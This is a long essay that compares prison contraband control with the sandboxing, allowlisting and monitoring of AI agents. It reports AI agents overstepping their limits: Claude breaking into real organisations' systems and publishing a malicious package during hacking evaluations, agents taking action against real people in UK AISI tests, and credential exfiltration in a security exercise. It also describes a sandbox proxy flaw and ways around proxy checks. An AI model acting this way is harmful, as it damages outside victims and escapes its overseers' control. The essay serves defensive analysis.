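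These lists also save users many interruptions. In its May 2026 account of how it contains Claude, Anthropic reported that sandboxing Claude Code, with network access denied by default, cut permission prompts by 84%. This may improve safety indirectly, because people who see too many prompts stop reading them, but the figure doesn't measure accidents. It suggests that most of what the agent tried to do fell within limits that someone could set in advance.

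### What one entry grants

In the Claude Cowork flaw, every part of the sandbox worked as its designers had intended. The proxy checked where the user's files were going but not whose account would receive them.

Anthropic now prefers to think of each entry on its list as a "capability grant", because an entry allows everything the server can do. It concluded that it had been wrong to treat entries as destinations that were safe to contact. The entry that let Cowork reach Anthropic's servers also permitted file uploads to any Anthropic account, including the attacker's.

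A request to a server has at least four parts: the destination, the function, the account and the content. A list of allowed domains restricts only the destination. If the list names ten servers that offer fifty functions each, a reviewer sees only ten lines, but the agent can use 500 functions, each with any account for which it has a key.

The repair is a proxy that accepts only requests that carry the session's own token, which restricts the account as well. It also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material for the sender. Anthropic could narrow the entry this way because it runs the servers and knows what they do. A developer who approves somebody else's website usually knows much less about it. The documentation for Claude Code warns that approving a broad domain such as GitHub's can let data leak out. It also warns that the standard proxy relies on the site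 name the program supplies and does not decrypt the traffic, so code in the sandbox may be able to name an approved site and reach a different one.

Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, call a list of network addresses "necessary but not sufficient" for the same reason. Sandlock, their sandbox for Linux, can also filter requests by type and by the part of a site they concern, so a developer could let an agent read a site's documentation but not post there. To filter encrypted traffic this way, Sandlock has to decrypt each request, which works only if the programs inside trust a certificate that the sandbox supplies. Otherwise, it checks only destinations. Decryption also exposes everything the agent sends, including passwords, to one more component.

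Developers can write equally detailed rules for tools. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a system that checks each tool call against a signed list of what the agent may do. The list can cap each payment and the day's total, so the system can catch small payments that add up as well as single large ones. The check takes a median of 53 milliseconds. In a public test with a $5,000 bounty, attackers manipulated the model 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy. A similar group of attackers failed in all 879 attempts under a restrictive policy.

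Uchibeke works for the company behind the system, but my main doubt about the result doesn't depend on that.

One would expect a score of zero if the actions the attackers wanted were not on the list. The score shows that the attackers could not talk their way past the gate, but not that the permitted actions were harmless. Uchibeke says that the system does not defend against harmful side effects of actions within the agent's authority.

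### How widely developers sandbox their own agents

AI companies also use agents for their own research and engineering, where an agent may be able to reach model weights or training systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) found that practice varies. Anthropic says it uses combinations of sandboxing and website allowlists for its internal agents, but sandboxes only some of them. OpenAI requires isolation for any workload that runs model-written or otherwise untrusted code. Neither company gives the share of its agents that are sandboxed, so outsiders can't tell which confines more of them.

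The gap matters because unconfined agents might start "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, covered internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It concluded that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very robust. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators with employee-like access to test companies' sandboxes and permissions directly, and know of no attempt to do so yet.

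### Exact enforcement of an inexact list

Allowlists may transfer to AI better than other prison measures, because software can enforce them exactly. A proxy applies the same check to the thousandth request as to the first, and an agent can't befriend it. Two sandboxes with the same software and settings should allow the same requests, while prisoners who move between prisons can't expect the same items to be allowed. Refusals also do much less harm to people, since a refused file may delay somebody's work but won't leave anyone unable to see.

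But software enforces a list only where the check runs. If Claude Code's sandbox can't start, by default it shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox. If the sandbox blocks a command, Claude may retry it outside the sandbox with the user's permission. Claude Code also combines the lists of writable folders from the company, the user and the project, so permissions can pile up much as newspapers do in a cell. These forms of tolerance and accumulation are easier to deal with than those in prisons, because Anthropic documents them and an administrator can switch off each of the first two with a single setting.

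Mistakes in the settings are harder to notice. Charnock and colleagues report that machines for Anthropic's cybersecurity tests had live internet access by mistake, and that models meant to be isolated used it to break into three organisations' systems.

A developer also has to write the list before the agent decides what to do. Wang and Zheng give the example of an agent that installs software packages and then runs tests. The installation needs network access and the tests may not, but a single list for the whole job allows it for both. Sandlock can withdraw network access when it detects that the tests have started, much as workshop staff collect the tools at the end of a shift. Wang and Zheng use a program's name only as a signal to tighten the limits, because hostile code can rename programs.

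Enforcing a list exactly also means enforcing its mistakes every time. Federal prison staff look for odd markings, labels and postmarks even on boxes that arrive by an approved route, and an officer can hold back a permitted item because something about it seems wrong. Cowork's original proxy made no such checks and would have let the attacker's upload through every time. Developers can add a monitor that looks for strange behaviour, but monitors make errors too, and the reason for preferring a list was that it can be enforced exactly.

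How useful exact enforcement is therefore depends on the entry. It helps a great deal with a read-only folder or a credential that works on one branch, because the developer can say in a sentence what the agent will be able to do with it. It helps less with a large web service, because even if the proxy matches the name correctly every time, nobody at the company has a full list of what the service does.

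## Removing or redesigning dangerous objects

A property list can only allow or ban a toothbrush, but a prison could also sell one that nobody can make into a knife. This is an example of affordance removal, which means redesigning an object, or taking it away, so that people can no longer use it for harm. From 2003 to 2006, a group led by Paul Biermann at Johns Hopkins University tried this on some of the objects found in the weapons survey.

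### Softer toothbrushes and weaker blades

Eight of the group's 14 members worked in corrections and six at the university. They ranked the objects they most wanted to change, with two tied for first place. Biermann's final report to the US Justice Department describes what they did about each:

| Rank | Object | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Razors | Soft handle, and a blade that breaks into short pieces |
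| 1 | Hard plastic | No redesign; the group studied detectors instead |
| 2 | Padlocks | No prototype reported |
| 3 | Toothbrushes | Soft handle that nobody can melt or sharpen |
| 4 | Mop and broom handles | Foam handle that bends and then breaks |
| 5 | Fencing material | Design proposed for the ties; no prototype reported |

The group decided to start with weapons that could kill. That may be why brooms rank so low, even though they injured more staff in the survey than anything else.

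Ordinary toothbrushes are made of a plastic that softens when heated and hardens as it cools, so a prisoner can reshape the handle or grind it to a point. The group cast its handles from a rubbery plastic that doesn't melt once it has set and is too soft to sharpen. Only the part near the bristles had to be firm. In one variant, a filler lowered the cost and made the handle crumble if someone tried to reshape it.

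Razors were harder to redesign because they have to stay sharp enough to shave with. The group left the edge intact but weakened the rest of the blade by cutting slots almost through to the edge. It also glued the blade into its holder, so that anyone who prises it out gets only short pieces. The pieces could have been shorter, but the group was modifying commercial blades and had to work around their existing holes.

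The soft handles needed stiffening, so the group put a thin fibreglass rod inside. It then realised that a prisoner could pull out the rod and sharpen it, so the next version used a cardboard rod. The group also designed a shorter, thicker razor handle that needed no rod. The prototype broom also has stiffening rods, inside its foam head. Biermann doesn't say what they are made of or how hard they would be to remove.

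Padlocks show the limits of this kind of redesign. A padlock has to be hard and fairly heavy to keep a thief out, and the same properties make it dangerous in a fight. Some prisons in the survey just sold small ones.

The group discussed asking engineering students to make weapons from the prototypes, or holding a contest for prison officers. Either would have been a good way to find another problem like the fibreglass rod, but Biermann doesn't report that they took place. Several corrections departments asked when they could test the new objects, but Biermann doesn't report a field trial. The money ran out in September 2006, while the university was still trying to license the designs. So the group showed that it could build the objects, but not that they would prevent injuries or that prisoners would tolerate them.

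### Hanging points in hospitals and prisons

Better evidence comes from psychiatric wards, where hospitals have removed fixtures that patients could use to hang themselves. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for veterans, wrote a checklist of such hazards after its investigations linked most suicides and attempts on its wards to the physical surroundings. Mills, Watts and colleagues (2010) report in *A Checklist to Identify Inpatient Suicide Hazards in Veterans Affairs Hospitals* that 113 facilities found 7,642 hazards in the project's first year and dealt with 5,834 (76%). In November 2007 the VA made the checklist compulsory for every hospital with a ward for actively suicidal patients. Staff go through it every three months.

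In *Sustained Effectiveness of the Mental Health Environment of Care Checklist*, Watts, Shiner and colleagues (2016) counted the suicides on these wards from 2000 to 2015. There were 24 before the checklist became compulsory and five afterwards. The rate fell 82%, from 4.2 to 0.74 per 100,000 admissions. Three of the five later deaths came in 2008, and there were none from 2013 to 2015.

The yearly figures make the checklist's contribution to the decline less certain. The rate had already fallen from 6.1 in 2002 to 2.4 in 2007. A straight line fitted to the rates for 2001 to 2007 falls by half a point a year. If extended, it predicts an average of 1.7 for 2008 to 2010, close to the actual 1.6, but it also reaches zero in 2012. Falling rates usually level off before zero, so the earlier trend probably doesn't explain everything. Hospitals had also been investigating adverse events since 1999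 and may have been fixing hazards before they had the checklist. If so, the earlier decline would also be evidence for removing hazards. With only a few deaths a year, the figures can't show how much the checklist contributed.

The evidence that the improvement lasts is more convincing. Watts and colleagues point out that programmes that depend on training staff tend to fade. This programme changed the ward fittings, which remain even when all the staff have changed, and it showed no loss of effect in seven years.

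Watts and colleagues also admit that the checklist may have delayed some deaths until after patients went home, where a count of deaths in the hospital would miss them. This is a serious possibility because the risk of suicide rises after discharge. *Rethinking suicide prevention* puts the suicide rate in the first month after discharge at 133 to 300 times that of the general population.

After national guidance directed British hospitals to remove curtain rails that would not collapse under a person's weight, researchers found no further deaths among psychiatric inpatients involving those rails. But according to *Umbrella review of psychosocial and ward-based interventions to reduce self-harm*, inpatient suicide rates in the UK have not changed since 2016, although safety work has concentrated on changing the surroundings and restricting patients. Hospitals may have already removed the worst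 hazards by then. Staff can also overlook hazards. *Inpatient suicide in psychiatric settings* describes two researchers who asked patients about their ward's weak points. Most of the patients had already looked for them, and they named many that the staff had missed.

Prisons in England and Wales have special cells with as few hanging points as possible, but nobody has measured their effect in the way that the VA did. In IAPDC's *Ligature deaths in prisons in England and Wales* (2025), the Independent Advisory Panel on Deaths in Custody gives rates of between 76 and 130 deaths per 100,000 prisoners for each year from 2014 to 2024. The rate was 91 in the first of those years and 85 in the last, with no clear trend. (The panel's summary gives an average of 77 per 100,000, but that seems to be the average number of deaths. Its yearly rates average about 92.)

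The panel could not establish how many cells meet the official standard, so a flat rate doesn't show that the cells fail. The panel also found no research on which features of the cells help. Victorian prisons are harder to convert than modern ones, and governors decide how much of their budget to spend on conversion.

Results seem to have been better in police cells. The UK government's *Deaths in police custody* (2021) attributes large falls in deaths since the late 1990s partly to the removal of hanging points. However, police also began checking cells more often and logging the checks, so removal can't explain the whole fall. Police Professional's *More must be done to prevent ‘avoidable deaths’ in police custody* reports that apparent suicides after release consistently outnumber deaths in custody. That alone doesn't prove that deaths have moved from the cell to the home, since people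 spend far longer at home than in a police cell.

### How often harm moves elsewhere

Criminologists call such a shift displacement. Guerette (2009), in *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, lists five forms, in which offenders change the time, place, target, method or type of crime. Displacement is a common objection to measures that block a crime without changing the people who want to commit it.

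Guerette and Bowers (2009) tested the objection in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*. They reviewed 102 evaluations of such measures, in which researchers had checked 574 times for displacement or for diffusion, where crime also falls in places or ways that the measure did not target. Researchers found signs of displacement in 26% of these checks and signs of diffusion in 27%. When crime did move, the amount that moved was on average smaller than the reduction the measure had achieved.

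The 26% is the share of checks in which researchers saw any sign of displacement, however small, not the share of crime that moved. Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* warns that many of the studies behind this figure had weak designs and that most could not compare the crime displaced with the crime prevented. Guerette and Bowers could work out an overall result from only 13 studies. A later review of 43 studies covering larger areas, *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, also found that displacement was uncommon.

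This research is about crime in general, and prisons differ from streets in ways that make switching to another method more likely in some respects and less likely in others. A prisoner who wants to hurt someone on the same wing can't give up and go home, as a burglar can when a neighbourhood becomes harder to rob, and has all day to think of another method. But a cell contains far fewer substitutes than a city. The closest figure in the review is for changes of method, which researchers saw in 11 of 49 checks, too few to support strong conclusions.

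Still, a simple formula shows what a prison would need to know:

**Net reduction = harm through the removed route × (1 − share displaced)**

In Guerette's example, a measure prevents 100 crimes in one place and causes 50 somewhere else, so the share displaced is 0.5 and the net reduction is 50 crimes.

In the weapons survey, the prisons that replied reported that 33 prisoners were injured with locks in one year. Nobody has measured how many of those attacks would have happened with something else if the prisons had banned padlocks. If we assume, for illustration, that a third would have, the ban would have reduced injuries by 33 × (1 − 1/3) = 22.

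The formula works only if the displaced share measures harm rather than incidents. If the 11 displaced attacks each did twice as much damage as an attack with a padlock, they would count as 22, so the displaced share would be two thirds and the net reduction would be 11. If they each did three times as much damage, the net reduction would be zero.

Redesigning a dangerous object may displace less harm than removing it. If brooms are removed, prisoners in a melee will probably pick up whatever else is nearby. If the brooms are made of foam instead, some prisoners will pick up a foam broom. But someone who plans an attack in advance would soon learn not to use one.

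### What prisoners lose

The formula leaves out how a ban hurts prisoners who never meant any harm. The surveyed prisons held about 127,000 prisoners. If they all had padlocks, a ban that prevented 22 injuries would have taken padlocks from about 5,800 prisoners for each injury prevented. Those prisoners would have had a harder time protecting their belongings, and some of the resulting thefts would have led to fights.

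Most restrictions are smaller than this. Some of the prisons in the survey sold food only in pouches and allowed only short toothbrushes and see-through appliances. Others handed out razors one at a time and collected each one after use. Each restriction is a minor nuisance, but a prisoner lives with all of them, perhaps for decades. Restrictions on tools may do more harm in the long run, because prisoners can't learn a trade without handling its tools.

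Removing objects can also increase the harm it is meant to prevent. Inspectors of men's prisons in England and Wales, cited by IAPDC, named frustration and anxiety from long hours locked up, and a lack of purposeful activity, among the factors behind self-harm and suicide. Emptying a cell leaves its occupant with less to do. Prison staff use tear-resistant clothing and bedding only as a last resort, and police officers have to weigh the danger of leaving a person's clothes against the distress of taking them, because distress may itself raise the risk. The Scottish Prison Service has encouraged its staff to rely less on special clothing and more on contact and support, which take more staff time.

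### Taking access away from an agent

When a developer takes something away from an AI agent, most of the cost falls on the user:

| Access removed | What this prevents | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Internet | Sending files out; reading hostile web pages | New software packages, current documentation, any task that happens online |
| Writing | Damaging, deleting or altering files | The finished work, since the agent can only report and advise |
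| Credentials | Theft of passwords and keys | Work in the user's accounts, unless something outside the sandbox supplies the key |

Removing a dangerous capability sometimes takes very little away from the user. An agent that answers questions about a company's sales doesn't need to change the sales database, and Anthropic notes that developers can deploy an agent with read-only access far more widely than one that can write to a live system. The same restriction would make a programming agent much less useful. Of Anthropic's three main agent products, Claude's chat website limits possible damage most tightly. It also limits Claude the most, because Claude works in a container and can't reach the user's own files.

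Anthropic loosened the design of Claude Cowork because of this kind of drawback. In the first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no program outside had the authority to grant it an exception. But if the virtual machine failed to start, the product was useless and Claude couldn't help the user find the fault. Anthropic moved the loop that runs the model out of the virtual machine, so that it runs directly on the user's computer, and left only code execution inside. It judges that this reduced security only a little, because the virtual machine still controls which files and networks the code can reach.

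Removing dangerous objects can also allow more freedom. Users of Claude Code approved about 93% of the permission requests they saw, so the requests stopped very little. If an agent can't reach anything valuable, a developer can let it run unattended without permission requests. Prisons can't relax supervision as much, since a prisoner at risk of suicide still needs watching even in a cell with no hanging points.

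### Why removing one command achieves little

A developer worried about deleted files might remove the delete command from an agent's shell. The displaced share in the formula would be close to one, because the agent can write a replacement, just as it can for a file-copying program. It could also overwrite the file with nothing, which does the same damage.

It works much better to remove the permission. When Cowork opens a folder in the mode that forbids deletion, the refusal applies whichever program tries to delete something. (An agent that can still write to the folder can ruin a file's contents, so a user who cares about the contents needs read-only mode or a backup.)

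Removing the command would still prevent some careless deletions, in which the agent types a familiar command without thinking through the result. An agent that isn't trying to delete anything has no reason to look for another way. But an agent that considers the deletion part of its task may treat the missing command as one more fault to work around. As models get better at finding other routes, a larger share of the blocked deletions will probably happen anyway.

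### Secrets that never enter the sandbox

Credentials are the strongest example of a dangerous object to remove. In a planned security exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine set-up instructions. One step asked Claude to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The model's defences are meant to detect instructions that conflict with what the user wants, but here the user had supplied the instructions. Anthropic concluded that only restrictions on the agent's environment could have prevented this, either by blocking the outgoing message or by keeping the file out of reach.

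Keeping the file out of the sandbox's reach is the more complete defence. A program's output can depend only on its input, what it can read and chance. If a key is nowhere in the files, messages and memory that the sandbox can reach, code inside can produce it only by guessing, and a random 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible values. Even Lampson's covert channels can't leak the key, because the code doesn't have it.

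The argument holds only if the key never enters the sandbox. Developers sometimes leave a second copy in an old settings file or in a project's history, where an agent can read it. An outside service might also send the key back to the sandbox in an error message. Somebody therefore has to check what comes in as well as what the agent starts with.

A developer can let an agent use a key without giving the agent access to the key itself. A proxy outside the sandbox adds the key to approved requests, as Claude Code's does for GitHub, and the user loses little beyond some speed. Biermann's group had no such option with physical objects. It had to find a toothbrush plastic that was stiff enough to brush with but too soft to stab with, and it could not remove the weight that makes a padlock usable as a weapon.

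The proxy then becomes a target. If it runs on the same machine as the agent, an agent that takes control of the machine can also take the keys. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses two virtual machines. One runs the agent, and the other holds the keys, checks every file and network request against the user's rules, and keeps the log. The processor keeps each virtual machine's memory private, even from the operating system of the computer they share. The design assumes the agent may gain complete control of its own virtual machine. Even if the agent then gets around the network checks, it still doesn't have the user's keys.

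In tests on a development board, file operations and short network messages slowed by less than 15%, but network bandwidth fell by half or more. Abdollahi and colleagues expect this to have little effect on typical agent tasks, since most don't move much data. They have yet to adapt the design to Intel's and AMD's processors. They also don't try to prevent misuse of services that the user has approved. If the rules let an agent delete customer records through such a service, it can delete them without seeing the key.

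## Searches, detectors and what they miss

A developer can keep keys out of a sandbox by deciding what goes in, but prison staff have much less control. Some contraband gets past the gate and prisoners make more from permitted goods, so officers also have to search inside the prison, and they rarely learn how much they missed.

### What 301 prisons found

The United States has no national statistics on prison contraband. The nearest substitute is the National Survey of Correctional Contraband, which the Urban Institute, a research organisation, piloted in 2019. *Contraband and Interdiction Modalities Used in Correctional Facilities* (Peterson, Kim and Shukla, 2024) reports the results. The institute approached nine state prison systems, and six took part: Arkansas, Florida, Oregon, Tennessee, Texas and Wyoming. Their staff answered questions about 2018 for 301 prisons, roughly a fifth of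 the country's state prisons. These prisons held an average of 986 people.

The survey asked which methods each prison used, and on whom:

| Method | On prisoners | On visitors | On security staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random drug test | 100% | 3% | 89% |
| Random pat search | 97% | 22% | 85% |
| Regular pat search | 93% | 93% | 81% |
| Surveillance cameras | 89% | 84% | 86% |
| Dogs | 79% | 51% | 67% |
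| Walk-through metal detector | 69% | 80% | 75% |
| Whole-body scanner | 8% | 8% | 6% |

Almost every prison (98%) also searched cells, and 97% opened all social mail. But these percentages include any prison that used a method at all, so one that searches every cell weekly counts the same as one that does it twice a year.

Peterson and colleagues also visited eleven prisons and jails, where staff stressed searching by hand, with machines as a supplement. Legal limits on radiation from body scanners, for instance, make small non-metallic objects hard to see. Politics, available money or personal contacts with vendors often influenced what a prison bought more than evidence did.

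Prisons recorded an average of 33.6 finds of weapons, 31.0 of phones, 28.5 of drugs, 13.0 of tobacco and 8.1 of alcohol in the year. The counts varied widely between prisons, with some reporting no weapons and one reporting 585. The survey counted incidents rather than items, so a bag of ten phones may appear as one find.

The weapons figure equals about 34 finds per 1,000 prisoners. In the 2002–03 survey by Lincoln and colleagues, staff confiscated about 9 per 1,000, even though all of those prisons were medium or maximum security and a quarter of the Urban Institute's were minimum or low. Weapons may have become more common, but the two surveys covered different states, and officers may have searched harder, counted more things as weapons or recorded more of their finds.

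Peterson and colleagues then used a statistical model to look for features associated with more finds, holding constant the other recorded features, such as a prison's size, age and security level. Each additional kind of interdiction measure was associated with about 15% more finds overall, 21% more drug finds and 29% more phone finds. These differences compound, so a prison with five more kinds of measure than an otherwise similar one would record about twice as many finds overall.

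The measures may still work. Peterson and colleagues suggest that prisons with a serious contraband problem adopt more of them, much as people with more illnesses take more medicine. Using more measures should also uncover more of the contraband present. Suppose one prison contains 100 phones and its staff find 30. Another contains 60 and its staff, who have better detectors, find 36. The second prison records more finds but has only 24 phones left, compared with 70 in the first.

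We can't tell these explanations apart using the survey, because it covers one year and has no independent count of what staff missed. Prisons with more security staff per prisoner also recorded fewer finds. If finds depended only on effort, we would expect those prisons to record more, so they may really have less contraband. Peterson and colleagues advise the same caution about that result.

### Half a million body scans

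One way to get a clearer answer is to introduce a measure in only some prisons and compare them with the rest. England and Wales had a chance to do this with X-ray body scanners, which show objects hidden inside a prisoner's body. Under a £100 million security programme announced in 2019, the Ministry of Justice installed 75 scanners in 74 men's prisons.

By March 2024, staff had carried out almost 520,000 scans with these machines, and more than 53,000 of them, about one in ten, were positive. In a written answer to Parliament in September 2025, Jake Richards, replying for the Ministry of Justice, cited the number of positive scans as proof of the scanners' "clear impact".

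The ministry's own evaluation, *Security Investment Programme (SIP) Overview and Outcome Study* (Ramzan, Harries and colleagues, 2024), cautions that a positive result is only an operator's reading of an image. Some readings may be wrong, and a prisoner who gets rid of an object and goes through the scanner again can account for several scans. The ministry's statistical release, *Prison Security Investment Programme* (2023), adds that staff may scan a prisoner only if they have intelligence or reasonable suspicion and no other kind of search would do. The one-in-ten figure therefore covers prisoners whom staff already suspected, and the rate among all arrivals is probably much lower.

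The more important missing figure is how often a negative scan was wrong. By October 2023 staff had recorded 373,745 negative results and 14,298 inconclusive ones. The published counts would be the same whether 100 of the negatives were wrong, which would make the scanners very accurate, or 50,000 were, which would mean they missed about as much as they caught.

Ramzan and colleagues say they could not measure the programme's impact. The ministry put scanners in every closed men's prison, which left no similar prisons without scanners for comparison, and the pandemic changed who entered prisons during the same period. They relied mainly on interviews and focus groups with 183 people in 12 prisons, 31 of them prisoners. Staff and prisoners generally agreed that scanners stopped some objects and deterred some people from smuggling. Some staff ranked the scanners as the most important of the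 new physical measures, while others ranked them as the least important because a body can hold only a limited amount. Intelligence analysts noticed more phones in prisoners' property parcels and thought the scanners might have led people to smuggle them that way.

The same programme paid for stricter searches of staff and visitors at the gates of 42 prisons, with metal-detecting archways, handheld wands, drug dogs and extra employees. Some staff said that the searches worked when prisons did them consistently, but many prisons didn't. When the prison service asked, some prisons reported searching this way all the time and others none of the time. A detector that catches 80% of the contraband passing through it, but operates only two days in five, would catch about 32% overall. The extra employees weren't reserved for the gate, so managers moved them elsewhere when they were short of people.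 In the year to March 2023, almost 19% of the support staff who often run prison gates left the service, and 42% of those in post had less than two years' experience.

(The study treats the dogs as part of a package, so it gives no separate estimate of what they add.)

Corrective Services NSW, which runs prisons in the Australian state of New South Wales, also evaluated full-body scanners. It found evidence that they could detect contraband while being less invasive for prisoners and safer for staff. These benefits may be the best reason to buy a scanner, since they hold even if it finds no more than a strip search would.

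### How long a hidden object lasts

Some simple arithmetic shows what a prison gains by searching more often or more thoroughly. Suppose that on any given day staff search a particular cell with probability *s*, and that a search uncovers a particular object with probability *d*. The chance that they find the object that day is *s* × *d*, and on average it lasts

**1 / (*s* × *d*) days.**

If staff search a cell about once a month and each search finds half of what is there, the chance of finding a given object on any day is 1/30 × 1/2 = 1/60. The average object therefore lasts 60 days, just as it takes six throws of a die on average to get a six, which has a 1/6 chance on each throw. Staff find half of the objects within 42 days, but 36% are still there after 60 days and 5% after 180.

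Searching every 15 days would cut the average to 30 days, and so would using a perfect detector once a month. Detection can't improve beyond that, because *d* can't go above 1, but more frequent searches would shorten the average further. They would also take up more of officers' time and disrupt prisoners' lives more, and the formula doesn't include those effects.

It also assumes that every search has the same chance of success, which is optimistic. Officers who find half of the contraband may be finding nearly everything in some places and almost nothing in others. If half the objects have a 90% chance of being found in each search and the other half have a 10% chance, a first search still finds half of them. But the first group lasts 33 days on average and the second lasts 300, so the overall average is 167 days instead of 60. Repeating the same search does little about the second group.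 Even a less effective method would help more if it works in places where the first doesn't.

The formula also shows why a prison's yearly finds are a poor measure of how well it searches. Suppose phones arrive at a steady rate and leave only when staff find them. In the long run, staff will find as many as arrive, however well they search. In the average prison in the US survey, that would be 31 a year. If each phone lasts 60 days before staff find it, about five are in use at any time. If searches are so poor that each phone lasts 300 days, about 25 are in use, but the prison still reports 31 finds a year.

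If that second prison improved its searches, its finds would rise for a while as staff cleared the backlog and then fall back to 31. They would stay lower only if fewer phones came in. A manager who judged the new method by its second year might well cancel it. (Real phones also break, and their owners get moved or released, so finds would fall somewhat short of arrivals.)

Unlike phones, drugs get used up. With the same monthly searches, a drug that someone takes within three days of its arrival has only about a 5% chance of being found, so prisons also look for traces of drugs in prisoners' bodies.

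### Drug tests and the drugs they miss

By March 1996, every prison in England and Wales had introduced mandatory drug testing, and staff tested a random tenth of prisoners each month. The tests could detect cannabis for about three weeks after use, but heroin and cocaine for only about three days. Critics feared that prisoners who smoked cannabis would switch to heroin, which is more dangerous, especially when prisoners share needles.

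The number of prisoners taking hard drugs had risen by 80% since drug testing began, according to British Medical Journal figures reported by The Independent. The newspaper also reported that, around the same time, prisoners at Wayland, a low-security prison in Norfolk, told inspectors that the tests were increasing the use of heroin and crack cocaine.

The 80% figure refers to a rise from 4.1% to 7.4% in the share of random tests that were positive for opiates, such as heroin, or for benzodiazepines, which are tranquillisers, between the first four months of a new programme and the next six. The rise was a good reason to investigate, but it is weak evidence that cannabis smokers had switched, because it doesn't show whether any individual prisoner moved from one drug to the other.

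The Prison Service commissioned two studies, which a minister summarised in the House of Lords (Hansard 1998, the official record of Parliament). The National Addiction Centre's draft report found no direct support for substantial switching from cannabis to opiates. Edgar and O'Donnell, at Oxford, found that 4% of the drug misusers in their sample had tried heroin for the first time because of the tests. They had interviewed 148 recently tested prisoners in five prisons (*Mandatory Drug Testing in Prisons*), so the 4% can't be more than six people.

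Six people out of 148 is a small number, but it may still be too many. If the tests led six people to try heroin and a hundred others to give up cannabis, some doctors would still say the harm outweighed the benefit.

By 2002 the government had five more years of results. Beverley Hughes, a Home Office minister, told the House of Commons that drug misuse in prisons had fallen significantly, that much of the fall was in cannabis, and that opiate use was static (Hansard (2002)). Hughes took this as a sign that the drug strategy was working. On the face of it, this also counts against the idea that prisoners were switching from cannabis to opiates, because opiate use would then have risen.

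However, the tests made a switch from cannabis to heroin hard to detect. Among prisoners who used a drug once a month, a random test would detect cannabis in about 70% (21 days out of 30) but heroin in only 10% (3 days out of 30). If 7 in every 100 prisoners had switched from monthly cannabis use to monthly heroin use, cannabis positives would have fallen by about five percentage points and opiate positives would have risen by less than one. Other prisoners giving up heroin could easily have hidden such a small rise. A large move to daily heroin use would have shown up clearly, since a daily user tests positive at any time. The figures therefore make a mass switch to heroin unlikely, but they don't rule out a fair amount of occasional use.

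Later, prisoners took up drugs that the tests did not detect at all. Synthetic cannabinoids, often called Spice, are laboratory-made chemicals that act on the same parts of the brain as cannabis. They spread through English prisons in the 2010s, but routine testing did not cover them until 2016. Until then, a prisoner who switched from cannabis to Spice went from a positive test to a negative one, and this appeared as an improvement in the official figures.

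Testing gave prisoners one reason to make that change. Spice was also cheap, and for years people outside could legally buy many versions of it. Drug use was changing outside prisons too. A review of substance misuse by HM Inspectorate of Prisons describes a well-evidenced fall in illicit opiate use in the community. It also warns that nobody can know for certain how much drug misuse there is in prisons or of what kind.

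Some prisons also carry out fewer random tests than they should. Researchers visited six prisons in 2023 for RAND's *Tackling Drug Misuse in Prisons* and deliberately included some that were missing their testing targets.

A developer who monitors an AI agent for a fixed list of bad behaviours could be misled in the same way. If the count of listed behaviours falls, the agent may have improved, or it may be misbehaving in ways that aren't on the list.

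### Six runs in 141,006

The transcript of a run (one attempt at a task, from start to finish) usually includes the model's written reasoning as well as the agent's commands. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic searched its own transcripts for similar incidents.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the search, which covered 141,006 runs of hacking exercises in which Claude could have had internet access. In six of those runs, which made up three incidents, Claude broke into the systems of real organisations. The six runs used the test machines with accidental internet access that Charnock and colleagues mention. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation with no internet access.

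Six in 141,006 is one run in 23,501, which is rare enough to make searching difficult even with a good detector. Suppose a screening program catches all six but also flags 1% of innocent runs. That would produce about 1,410 false alarms, so only 6 of the 1,416 flagged runs, or 0.4%, would be real. At half an hour per run, one person would need almost 18 working weeks to check them all, and would have to stay alert through hundreds of false alarms in a row. To get the false alarms down to six, the program would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.004%.

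Prison staff reduce this problem by scanning only people they already suspect, so a larger share of scans find something. In a later search, Anthropic did much the same in two stages. A first scan checked about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million (1.9%), which Claude then read. The first stage can be crude, provided it rarely misses anything, because the second stage removes the false alarms.

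Anthropic needed the wider search because the July review had missed a fourth incident. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, staff found a set that the first review had not covered, from runs that also turned out to have had internet access. One transcript showed a break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs. In the formula, *s* was zero for those transcripts, so the value of *d* made no difference. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

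Developers have an advantage over prison officers, who can't search a cell as it was seven months ago. When Anthropic learned that its first search had a gap, it could go back and search the records from January again.

A late search does little for the victims, though. The first three incidents began in April, and Anthropic found them in late July. Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. In one incident, Claude published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed during the hour or so it was online. Finding a phone after 60 days is still useful because its owner would have gone on using it. But much of the harm from a stolen password or a copied database may come within minutes, and finding the transcript in July doesn't reverse it.

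Speed therefore matters more for agents than for most cell searches. According to Anthropic's later assessment, each of the seven runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, which would have given a live monitor plenty of time to step in. Anthropic lists real-time monitoring among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, along with checking the internet connections before the tests began.

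The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, learned a similar lesson when agents took action against real people in a small number of its test runs. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, but these actions were not part of their task. It paused its riskiest tests, and UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute introduced real-time monitoring and tighter internet controls before resuming them.

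### Checking each action before it runs

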